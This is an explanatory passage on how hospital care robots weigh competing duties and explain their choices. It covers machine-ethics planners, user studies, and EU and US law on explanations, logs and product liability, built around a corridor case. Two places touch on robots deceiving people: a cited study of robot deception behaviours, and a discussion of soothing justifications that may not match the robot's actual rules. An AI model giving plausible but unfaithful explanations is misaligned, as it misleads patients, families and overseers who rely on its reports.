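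An absolute norm would also make the robot act less sensibly. If any chance of a fall counts, the robot has to stop for a coat on the floor at an estimated probability of 0.02, delaying the antibiotic. Somebody therefore has to choose a cut-off, which again means choosing between the two patients.

Designers of care robots have tried to agree on such rules before building anything. The Normative Requirements Repository's *DressAssist* describes a robot that helps people dress and monitors their wellbeing. It has cameras, a voice system that picks up signs of distress, and a link to a smartwatch that detects falls. Its decisions take the form of SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns they express. An invented example is that the robot must call for support when the watch detects a fall, unless the user has refused such calls. A log could store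 which rule applied and whether the exception did, giving the family a short reason they could check. They might still dispute the exception, because an old man who refused calls last year may not have been thinking of a broken hip.

### Comparing duties

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson took a different approach with a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. When a patient refuses, the robot can accept the refusal, remind the patient later or notify a doctor. The doctor tells the program how much good the medicine does, how much harm a missed dose could cause, and how quickly. The program then rates each option on three duties: to benefit the patient, to prevent harm and to respect the patient's autonomy. Preventing harm counts for more as the hours pass, until it outweighs respecting the refusal and the robot notifies the doctor.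 The Andersons used a program to derive the balance between these duties from ethicists' verdicts on sample cases, so nobody had to make up the weights.

The robot can therefore explain its decision in terms that ward staff would recognise, by saying that the missed dose had become dangerous enough to override the patient's wishes. But this robot owes all three duties to the same patient, while the corridor robot has to weigh a duty to one person against a duty to another, who is in bed on a ward and can't object.

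Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), considers a case closer to the corridor one. A simulated robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the river and drown unless the robot rescues them, and the robot can also knock people in. It reasons with default rules, which link a fact to an obligation unless a higher-ranked rule overrides it. If someone is in the water, the robot has an obligation to rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it has an obligation not to push them off.

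The robot learns these rules from a "moral judge". If it ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to rescue them, and the robot adds that rule. The judge can use similar feedback to teach it how to rank the rules. In the experiments the judge was another piece of software, but in a real deployment it might be a group of people with a stake in the system.

Such a robot can easily explain that it broke off the delivery because someone was in the water. However, the package has no moral importance in this world, so a rescue harms nobody. The corridor robot would need another rule for the waiting patient, and the judge would have to rank it. Dargasz also acknowledges that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities, which the corridor decision mostly depends on. The robot's morals are also only as good as its judge's. If a robot has learned to rank rescue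 first, Dargasz considers it arguably sound for it to push one person off the bridge to save another from drowning, though many families would disagree.

### Planning under several moral theories

A hospital may not want to commit to a single standard. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, let a planner use several moral theories at once, ranked or unranked, and look for the plan that is easiest to defend. They test it on an old puzzle in which Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. His own supply arrives in two hours, and in each hour without insulin he has a 0.6 chance of dying.

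| Hal's choice | Both live | Only Hal dies | Only Carla dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the delivery | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| Take Carla's insulin now | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

His chance of surviving both hours is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If each death counts as −10, taking the insulin has an expected total of −5 and waiting has −8.4. A theory that adds up harms therefore favours taking the insulin, while an absolute rule against stealing favours waiting.

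To handle the conflict, Kolker and colleagues adapt a procedure by the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson called hypothetical retrospection. One imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the decision still seems defensible, given what one knew when making it. For every outcome of every plan, the program creates an argument that the plan was right. An argument from another plan attacks it, under a given theory, if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

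- Did the other plan's outcome do better by this theory?
- Could one have expected this in advance, because the other plan had better prospects by the same theory?

Suppose Hal waits and dies. The argument from "he took the insulin and both lived" attacks his decision, because that outcome is better and taking the insulin had the better expected total. Suppose instead that he takes the insulin and both of them die. Under the same theory, no argument from waiting succeeds, because waiting had worse prospects, so he was unlucky but didn't choose badly. The corridor robot's decision would be defensible in the same way under the second question if the shape turned out to be someone looking for an earring.

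A plan's non-acceptability is the probability that it ends in an outcome under attack, added up over the theories, and the planner chooses the plan with the lowest value. If only the number of deaths counts, waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84 and taking the insulin has 0. Adding an equally ranked rule against stealing puts every outcome of taking the insulin under attack, which raises its value to 1, while waiting stays at 0.84. Between these two plans, the planner would then choose waiting, although Hal will probably die. If the stakeholders rank lives above the law, the higher theory blocks the attacks from the lower one, and the planner chooses taking the insulin.

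Kolker and colleagues ran the planner on a larger version with different probabilities, ten-minute steps, a chance that someone catches Hal on the way, and the option of leaving Carla money. They also split the total into two theories, one covering only Hal's life and the other only Carla's.

| Theories | What the planner chose | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's life and Carla's life, equal rank | Take the insulin | 0.109 |
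| Carla's life ranked first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's life ranked first | Take the insulin | 0 |
| Both lives and a rule against stealing, all equal | Take the insulin | 0.237 |
| Hal's life and a rule allowing theft with compensation, both above Carla's life | Take it and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

Kolker and colleagues suggest that leaving money partly restores the defence of the theft. The last two rows don't show this cleanly, because the run with compensation also ranked Carla's life lower, which removes some objections by itself. The table does show how much the results depend on the ranking. In the rows with zeros, the stakeholders had settled the matter beforehand by deciding whose life came first, so the zeros aren't evidence of moral certainty.

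### The same method in the corridor

The method is simple enough to try on the corridor case, treating the three standards from the start of this section as equally ranked theories. Each entry below is the probability that the action leads to an outcome under attack.

| Action | Best total | Never leave a fallen person | Never delay urgent medicine | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 |
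| Alert staff and go on | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Stop and stay | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** |

The robot stops. Unlike the result "A person may have fallen", there is an objection to this one, because the medicine rule counts against stopping whatever the shape turns out to be. The nurse would hear that two standards support the stop and that the waiting patient has a complaint under a third.

However, continuing and alerting tie, although continuing exposes a fallen person to far more harm. The count depends on whether an outcome is attacked, not on how bad the outcome is. Kolker and colleagues also give a formula that they present as equivalent, but it counts every attacking argument separately and gives different results in the corridor. The medicine rule attacks each outcome of stopping from all four outcomes in which the robot keeps moving, so stopping scores 4. Continuing scores 4.2 and alerting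 has the lowest score, 2.8, so the robot would alert staff and go on.

The robot leaves if its programmer follows the formula and stays if the programmer follows the description in words. In either case, the programmer would not think of this as a moral decision. To find out why one patient came before the other, an investigator has to read the code as well as the list of theories.

The planner solved the insulin problem in less than a tenth of a second, but Kolker and colleagues expect the time to grow exponentially. They recommend the planner for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny. They suggest that an inquiry could reproduce the arguments afterwards, but they didn't test whether anyone finds the arguments helpful.

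### Whether people understand a robot's principles

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) did run such a test, on simpler explanations, in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*. Their software checks a plan against one of three principles. Under deontology, a plan is permissible if it contains no inherently bad action. Utilitarianism requires the plan to end in one of the best states the robot could reach. The do-no-harm principle forbids plans that cause a bad outcome, but allows bad outcomes that would have happened anyway.

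In the corridor, the last of these would permit the robot to drive past the person who fell, because the robot didn't cause the fall but would cause the medicine's delay by stopping. The family would be appalled, even if the software explained this verdict accurately and briefly.

The researchers recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245. Everyone read about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a man pulls a lever to divert it towards one person. They then read a robot's verdict with a reason based on one of the principles, such as "five saved lives is better than one saved life". Half the groups also read the robot's verdict on the alternative. Participants then read a new dilemma, in which the man can stop the trolley only by pushing someone off a bridge. They rated how likely the robot was to approve of each option.

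People who had read the utilitarian reason thought the robot more likely to approve of the push than those who had read either of the other reasons. This is decent evidence that people can use a one-sentence moral reason to predict a robot's judgment in a new case. Adding the alternative made no statistically significant difference, though most of the effects were in the expected direction.

The deontological result needs careful interpretation, because those participants had read only that pulling a lever isn't inherently bad. They used their own morality to infer that pushing a man is, and the inference was correct because the robot's list of bad actions matched their morality. A nurse who heard that the corridor robot "avoids inherently bad actions" would presumably assume that leaving someone on the floor was one of them.

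### Whether a justification changes the blame

In *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, Phillips and Malle (2025) studied robots that have to break one norm to keep another. In three experiments with 3,596 people, they compared plain explanations with justifications, which also name the norms or values that the action upheld. Justifications did more to reduce moral disapproval and restore trust, even among people who thought the robot had chosen wrongly. Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for that particular act but still believe it can generally make trustworthy decisions.

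An earlier set of studies found much smaller effects. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* (2021), a robot explained morally ambiguous behaviour by appealing to what was good, logical or normal, or to its own or other people's interests. When people saw the robot on video, the choice of appeal made no significant difference. When the robot was in the room, people held it less responsible for some behaviour if it appealed to what was normal, but otherwise little changed. The studies tested different things, and switching from one kind of appeal to another may matter less than offering a norm where there was none.

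Neither result shows that a justification has to be true to work. "I stayed because I never leave someone who has fallen" may calm the family just as well if the robot has no such rule. A manufacturer that tests its robot's explanations by how much they reduce complaints will tend to end up with soothing ones, whether or not they are accurate. This is a practical reason to insist on accuracy, as Arnold and colleagues do.

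### Who has to answer

The corridor robot can state a reason, but it can't regret the delay, make amends to the patient or decide that 20 was too low. In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Kropf argues that people can still treat such a robot as answerable. Answerability is the part of responsibility that involves owing others one's reasons. It has a subjective side, the reasons and justifications the actor gives, and an objective side, whether these are comprehensible and morally good. Care robots act in places where people routinely ask each other for reasons, so a patient may be entitled to demand an explanation from the robot itself. Kropf doesn't think this makes the robot a moral agent or accountable as a human would be.

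One objection is that an answer should be sincere. A nurse who explains why she left a patient stands behind her reasons and may later realize they were poor. Kropf concedes that present robots only approximate sincerity in a minimal sense. The nearest equivalent is probably fidelity, which engineers can test, whereas nobody can test a nurse's sincerity directly.

Babic and colleagues hold that people must justify the decision. They doubt that anyone could or should automate justification, because the facts used to train a model can't determine which ethical principle to adopt. If a decision turns out to be unjustified, the people responsible for it are blameworthy. On this view the robot can report that delay counted for 20, but only a person can defend the number. Someone who takes Kropf's side could reply that when the person on the floor asks why the robot isn't fetching help, they need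 an answer at once, and only the robot is there to give it.

A talking robot might also shield the people responsible for it from blame. A family that has heard a polite justification from the machine may not think to ask who set its weights. Arnold and colleagues reject the charge that explanations in terms of norms let designers escape responsibility, arguing that such explanations keep the norms explicit and traceable in the design. This seems right if someone actually traces them. It would help if the log recorded who approved each weight and when.

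A learned controller has no explicit priority weight to trace back to a person's decision. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm that nobody chose or could have foreseen, so that blaming any particular person seems unfair. But the manufacturer chose the training examples, and the hospital chose to put a robot with unstated priorities in charge of urgent medicine, so both can fairly be blamed for those choices. That blame differs from what a nurse would face if she had looked at both patients and decided to let one wait.

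*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports mixed evidence on how people judge artificial agents. Some experiments find that people judge them less harshly than humans who do the same thing, while others find as much blame or more. People's attention can also shift to the humans involved. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, participants considered robots that deceived people in several ways. They offered the fewest justifications, and most often mentioned someone other than the robot, when the deception concerned something hidden about the robot itself.

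The answers in the corridor case probably have to come from several places. The robot or its log can say why it stopped at 14:32:07. The designer has to defend the weights, and the hospital has to explain why it sent an urgent antibiotic by a robot that might stop on the way, with no arrangement for someone to come and collect it. If staff received a message and nobody came, they have something to explain too. (Who has to pay is a legal question.)

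The patient who waited is the least likely to ask for an explanation, because all they see is a late dose. A right to an explanation is of little use to someone who doesn't know the robot made a decision. Someone on the ward would have to tell the patient that the medicine was late because the robot had stopped for a person on the floor.

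## Answering a legal demand for reasons

A patient who learns that a robot delayed their antibiotic may want an explanation that the hospital is legally required to give. Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law that entitles people to know why a robot moved as it did. Several narrower laws apply, and they differ in who can ask, who has to answer and how detailed the answer must be.

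| Law | Who can ask | Who has to answer | What they can get | Is a short explanation enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | The person whose data the robot used | Usually the hospital | The logic of a fully automated decision | Yes, if it is accurate |
| EU AI Act, duties on logs | Public authorities | Manufacturer and hospital | Logs and technical documents | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person adversely affected in one of the listed uses | The hospital | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably |
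| EU Product Liability Directive | An injured person who sues | The manufacturer | Relevant evidence | Only together with the evidence |
| US court rules | Either side in a lawsuit | The other side, or a third party under subpoena | Relevant records, including logs | No |

### The right to information about automated decisions

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. These are mainly Article 22 decisions, which rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The organisation that controls the data, here usually the hospital, normally has a month to answer.

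The leading ruling on what the answer must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. An expert appointed by a second court thought she needed the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year to check Dun & Bradstreet's account.

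The Court of Justice held that the woman had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. A company also can't refuse to explain because the calculation is complicated. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

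That suggestion describes a counterfactual threshold, such as "The robot would have alerted staff and gone on if its estimate had been below about 67%." A printout of the corridor robot's log would not have the right form. The person must also be able to tell which of their data the system used, so the hospital would have to add that the robot relied on a camera image and not, for example, on medical records.

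The words "actually applied" seem to make fidelity a legal requirement. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave the woman apparently suggested she was creditworthy, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. If the Austrian court confirms this discrepancy, the company has to explain it. A hospital would have a similar problem if it sent a language model's plausible guess about a learned controller. The ruling doesn't settle whether an approximation, such as a surrogate model with a known error rate, would be acceptable.

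A manufacturer may object that the weights in its robot are trade secrets. Under the ruling, the organisation then has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law normally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A hospital can't hand over weights it doesn't have, so it would need a contract that obliges the manufacturer to supply them.

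The right belongs to the person whose data the robot used. Relatives can exercise it only if they have authority to act for that person. The GDPR doesn't protect the data of people who have died, so their families would have to rely on national law.

### Whether a robot's movement counts as a decision

A credit refusal is plainly a decision, but it is less clear that a robot stopping in a corridor is one. The question didn't arise in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The best textual argument for treating physical acts as decisions comes from recital 71 of the GDPR, under which a decision "may include a measure". The same recital mentions the analysis of a person's health, location and movements. In SCHUFA (2023), an earlier case on credit scoring, the Court also read "decision" broadly enough to cover a score that one company calculates and another relies on. A robot that drives past someone who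 has fallen could also affect that person far more than a refused phone contract would.

There are good arguments on the other side. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create rights by themselves, and this one's examples are online credit applications and recruitment. It also refers to decisions that evaluate personal aspects of someone. Steering round a visitor hardly involves evaluating them, although estimating whether someone has fallen probably does.

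Reading "decision" broadly would also have awkward consequences. Article 22 allows fully automated decisions with significant effects only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, and it restricts the use of health data further. If stopping for a fallen person were such a decision, the hospital would need a specific law or that person's explicit consent before the robot could stop. A court might avoid that result by reading "decision" narrowly.

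The person on the floor has a stronger claim to information than the patient who waited for the antibiotic, because the estimate of 0.7 was about the person on the floor. The patient who waited may have a better reason to complain, but the robot perhaps knew only that patient's ward number and the word "urgent".

Someone who can't show that there was an automated decision can still ask for a copy of their personal data under the rest of Article 15. The copy for the person on the floor should include the camera images and probably the estimate, since the Court of Justice of the European Union treats data that an organisation generates about a person as personal data. The hospital might have to blur other people in the images. The scores of −28.5 and −29.5 are harder to classify because they describe the robot's options more than the person.

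### The AI Act's duties on logs and oversight

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Article 13 requires instructions that help the hospital interpret the system's output and read its logs. Such instructions would have helped the exoskeleton investigators. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Manufacturers and hospitals must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

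These duties would help an investigator but don't guarantee a useful answer. Article 12 covers events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system. It doesn't require a hospital robot to store the options it rejected or their scores, so a log that recorded only "person on floor, stopped" might comply. Six months is also a short time to keep logs when a family first hears about the robot from a lawyer. A family can complain to the public authority that supervises these products, and the authority can demand documents, but the logging duties don't entitle the family to see the logs.

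The high-risk duties don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates depend on how the law classifies the robot.

| System | How the high-risk duties reach it | Date | Does Article 86 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot regulated as a medical device | Directly, alongside the device rules | 2 August 2028 | No |
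| Delivery robot regulated as machinery | Through new requirements in the machinery rules | By 2 August 2028 | No |
| System for triage of emergency patients | Directly | 2 December 2027 | Yes |

The first two rows apply if the product counts as high-risk, which normally means that an outside body has to assess it and that the AI is the product itself or a safety component. The Omnibus excluded AI used only for convenience or efficiency from the definition of "safety component", but AI still counts if its failure would endanger someone. Software that recognises people in front of a moving robot would probably qualify, even if the manufacturer advertised it as a way to speed up deliveries.

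The corridor robot is probably machinery, since it is meant to carry things, not to diagnose or treat anyone. The European Union took machinery out of the AI Act's direct regime and told the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The provisions to carry over cover the design rules on logs, transparency and oversight, and the manufacturer's duty to keep logs. They leave out Article 26, which sets out the duties of the organisation using the system. A hospital might therefore have a specific duty to keep a surgical robot's logs but not a corridor robot's.

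The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, goes further than the AI Act in one respect. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour, its safety software must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and these data must remain available for a year. A separate log must show which versions of the safety software were uploaded over the previous five years. An engineer investigating the stop at 14:32:07 would want these records, but the regulation provides for them only so that a manufacturer can prove to a national authority that the machine complies.

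A manufacturer that put at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties until it changes the design significantly. The date a hospital bought its robot doesn't matter. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, and this could cover some public hospitals.

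The rules for AI in medical devices may change again. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, reports that Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into the laws for each type of product, but that the Council insisted on keeping the AI Act and the device rules in parallel. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a December 2025 proposal to simplify the device rules would make them the main framework for AI in medical devices. That would put a surgical robot in much the same position as the delivery robot. The Council reports that Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, so the AI Act's present rules for devices remain the ones to plan for.

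Even without that reform, the Commission can limit particular AI Act duties, including those on logs and oversight, where the device rules already give equal protection. It has until August 2027 to specify the limits.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act appears to be the provision a family needs. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person requests the explanation from the organisation that used the system, not its manufacturer.

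But the right covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 86*. A surgical robot is classed as high-risk under a different annex because it is a medical device, so a patient injured by its decision can't rely on Article 86. The closest medical entry in Annex III covers systems for dispatching emergency services and triaging emergency patients.

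Suppose an emergency department used a robot to question new arrivals and rank them by urgency. A patient who waited too long because of a low ranking could ask the hospital for an explanation. The patient could still do so if the robot were also a medical device, because a system can fall under both annexes. The wording seems to allow a short answer that says, for example, what the robot ranked, which symptoms mattered most and what the nurse did with the ranking.

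The corridor robot also put one patient ahead of another, but its manufacturer didn't intend it for emergency triage. Article 86 is also harder to apply to robots that act alone, because it covers decisions an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of an AI system. A nurse's decision to follow a ranking fits that description better than a robot stopping by itself.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the Omnibus left it alone. In practice the right probably can't help anyone yet. Under the grace period, the Act applies to a listed system put into service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date, or once the deadline for public authorities arrives. That describes every triage system in use in 2026.

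Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, takes this to mean that the GDPR comes first. Article 86 therefore matters most when a human made the final decision with an AI system's help, because the GDPR right generally covers only fully automated decisions.

### Evidence under the Product Liability Directive

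A person injured by a medical robot can seek compensation as well as an explanation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Robots already on the market by that date stay under the 1985 directive, even if the accident happens years later, and that directive lacks the new one's rules on evidence.

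Under Article 9, claimants have to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees the software, and can require the manufacturer to present technical evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The manufacturer may therefore submit a short explanation with the log, but not in place of it.

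Article 10 gives the claimant several ways round the problem of proving a defect. The court has to presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. If the waiting patient became seriously ill, the third presumption wouldn't help the patient, because the corridor robot worked as designed. The first covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so a manufacturer that never recorded the rejected options hasn't failed to disclose them.

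Another rule partly closes that gap. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it is presuming is likely. The directive's recitals list machine learning and the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as examples of such complexity. The patient could probably use this rule more easily against a learned controller than against the explicit corridor model, whose weights an expert can read. A manufacturer has some reason to keep good records, because it may need them to rebut the presumption.

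A manufacturer with a readable model could still lose the case. The log would show that delay counted for 20, and the patient could argue that a robot carrying urgent antibiotics should give delay more weight. The court would then have to decide whether the design offered the safety that people are entitled to expect.

The directive covers claims against manufacturers and certain other businesses in the supply chain. If the patient blames the hospital for sending an urgent medicine by robot, national negligence law applies. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to get evidence from users of high-risk AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

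### The United States

The FDA regulates surgical robots as medical devices. A robot that only delivers supplies probably isn't one, because it isn't meant to diagnose or treat patients. For devices that use machine learning, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published guiding principles on transparency in 2024. They recommend telling users about a device's purpose, performance, limits and, "when available", its logic. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends including similar information in the labelling. None of this gives patients a right to an explanation of a particular action.

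The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has a test that sounds relevant, for deciding when software that advises health professionals isn't a medical device. One condition is that the professional can "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations and doesn't have to rely primarily on them. A program might qualify if it suggests a drug and shows the professional the patient data and guidelines behind the suggestion.

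This test covers software that makes recommendations, so it has little bearing on robots. The corridor robot, for example, stops without recommending anything. A program that plans bone cuts from a scan fails another condition because it analyses a medical image. Failing the test means that the FDA may regulate the software as a device, but it doesn't oblige the manufacturer to make the software's reasons reviewable.

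Hospitals have to tell the manufacturer within ten working days when a device may have caused a death or serious injury, and they also have to report deaths to the FDA. Federal law generally bars people from using the hospital's report as evidence in a private lawsuit, but the robot's log is ordinary evidence. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let a party demand relevant electronic records from the other side and subpoena them from a company outside the lawsuit. State courts, which hear many injury claims, have similar rules.

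A hospital that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve the log. If it lets the recorder overwrite the record of the stop after three weeks and the data can't be replaced, a federal court can order measures to make up for the loss. But the court must find that the hospital meant to deprive the other side of the log before it can tell the jury to assume the log was unfavourable to the hospital. The EU directive's presumption about undisclosed evidence does not require intent.

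The party that offers a log has to show that it is authentic, for instance with evidence that the recording system produces accurate results. The hearsay rule, which restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove what they assert, is less of an obstacle. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeal court held that a map marker placed automatically by Google Earth wasn't hearsay, because no person had made the statement. The same reasoning should cover a score of −28.5 that the robot calculated, but it wouldn't cover an engineer's later written interpretation of that score.

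A log may be admissible but prove little without someone to explain it. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, a patient sued after a da Vinci robot displayed error messages during his prostate operation and the surgeon had to finish without it. A federal court ruled for the manufacturer in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2010. The patient had no expert evidence that a defect in the robot had caused his injuries, and the error messages were not enough to prove it.

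### Who people blame when a surgical robot fails

The public's view of blame may affect whom patients sue and what jurors expect, though it doesn't decide legal liability. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 2,191 people in 78 countries about five hypothetical operations in which a patient was harmed. For each operation, respondents chose whether the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or someone else was most responsible.

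| What happened | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| A surgeon operating a robot remotely cut a major blood vessel | The operating surgeon, 67.6% |
| A robotic telescope gave the surgeon wrong information | Manufacturer, 69.6% |
| A robot misplaced a spinal screw although the surgeon had programmed it correctly | Manufacturer, 63.4% |
| A robot replaced a hip as planned under supervision, but the pain got worse | Surgeon, 45.6% |
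| A robot using its own new technique couldn't manage a complication | Manufacturer, 36.7% |

In the last case, 33.4% blamed the surgeon and 23.3% the hospital, so there was no majority. Jamjoom and colleagues point out that people still blamed surgeons who had little or no part in the robot's decisions. They link this to Madeline Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the human nearest to a complex machine takes the blame for its failure.

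That interpretation may be too strong. The surgeon in the hip case recommended and supervised the operation, and the surgeon in the last case referred the patient to the robot. Some respondents could reasonably have blamed the surgeons for those choices.

The cases differ in more than the robot's autonomy. In the two where a clear majority blamed the manufacturer, respondents read that the robot had given wrong information or departed from a correct plan. In the last two, they read of no specific fault. Respondents might therefore have disagreed about those two as much because they had no stated cause as because the robot was more independent. If so, a good explanation of what went wrong could change whom people blame.

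The organisers of the 2020 survey recruited some respondents through social media and paid others a dollar each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, so the sample doesn't represent any country's public. Respondents could also choose only one main culprit, while a court can often divide liability. One of the researchers worked for Medtronic, a company with an interest in surgical robots. Healthcare workers were slightly more likely than others to blame the surgeon and less likely to blame the manufacturer, but respondents' personal characteristics together explained very little of the variation.

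Jamjoom and colleagues note that American law sometimes shifts liability towards doctors as well. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, a manufacturer that has given the doctor adequate warnings may not have to compensate the patient. A surgeon who accepts a robot's plan on the basis of a one-sentence explanation could therefore bear more of the liability.

### Three accounts of the corridor case

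The hospital should prepare the accounts for the family, its own investigator and a court from the same preserved record. Before anyone writes to the family, an engineer should recalculate the logged scores, because the settings on the ward may differ from the documentation. If they match, the family of the person on the floor might receive this:

"At 14:32 the robot's software estimated from a camera image that there was a 70% chance your mother had fallen, so it stopped and stayed with her. If the estimate had been below about 67%, it would have alerted staff and gone on with an urgent delivery for another patient. It did not use your mother's name or medical records. The manufacturer decided how to weigh her safety against a late delivery, and the hospital accepted those settings. We have kept the full record. You can ask for the images of your mother and for a meeting with the person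 investigating what happened."

This account is short enough for data protection law, specifies which data the robot used, and mentions the other patient without identifying them. With a learned controller, the hospital would have to replace the 67% with something like "It came close to alerting staff instead, and we don't yet know what in the image made the difference." The hospital should send the patient who waited a separate letter that states how late the antibiotic was and doesn't identify the person on the floor.

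The investigator needs the material that the letter leaves out: the original log, the software and settings in use that day, the results of rerunning the decision, and staff accounts that nobody has edited to fit the log. The investigator also needs evidence about the robot's assumptions, such as how often a 70% estimate turns out to be a fall and how quickly staff respond to alerts on that ward. The investigator's report should include explanations that the evidence doesn't support, with the reasons for rejecting them. In the United States, a hospital may be able to keep analyses prepared for a recognised patient safety organisation out of a lawsuit, but this protection doesn't cover original records such as the log.

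A court needs evidence that the other side can challenge. The hospital should be able to show who copied the log and when, and that nobody has altered it since. An independent expert should be able to run the same software on the same inputs and get −28.5 and −29.5. The expert's report should separate what the log contains from what the expert infers, and give the error rate of any surrogate model. Witnesses from the manufacturer and the hospital would have to explain who chose 20 for delay and why.

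Even then, the log isn't enough to decide the whole case. If the waiting patient claims compensation, a medical expert has to say whether an earlier dose would have prevented the injury. If the person on the floor claims that help came too late, somebody has to show how soon staff would have answered an alert, which the robot's scores don't measure.

The letter to the family could establish very little of this. Its writer works for an organisation that may have to pay, and wrote it after the event from records it doesn't include. If a technician had changed the cost of delay on that ward and nobody had checked, the letter's figure of 67% would be wrong, and a reader couldn't tell from the letter.

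American courts have long distrusted after-the-fact accounts offered as evidence by the organisation that wrote them. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway tried to use a statement its engine driver had given two days after a crossing accident. The driver had since died, and the railway argued that the statement was an ordinary business record. The Supreme Court refused to admit it on that basis because such statements are useful mainly in litigation, not in running trains. A hospital that offered its own letter as proof of why the robot stopped would face the same objection.

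The family could still use the letter against the hospital, since American courts generally admit a party's own statements when its opponent offers them. In a European claim against the manufacturer, the letter might also help make the case plausible enough for the court to order the manufacturer to disclose its records.
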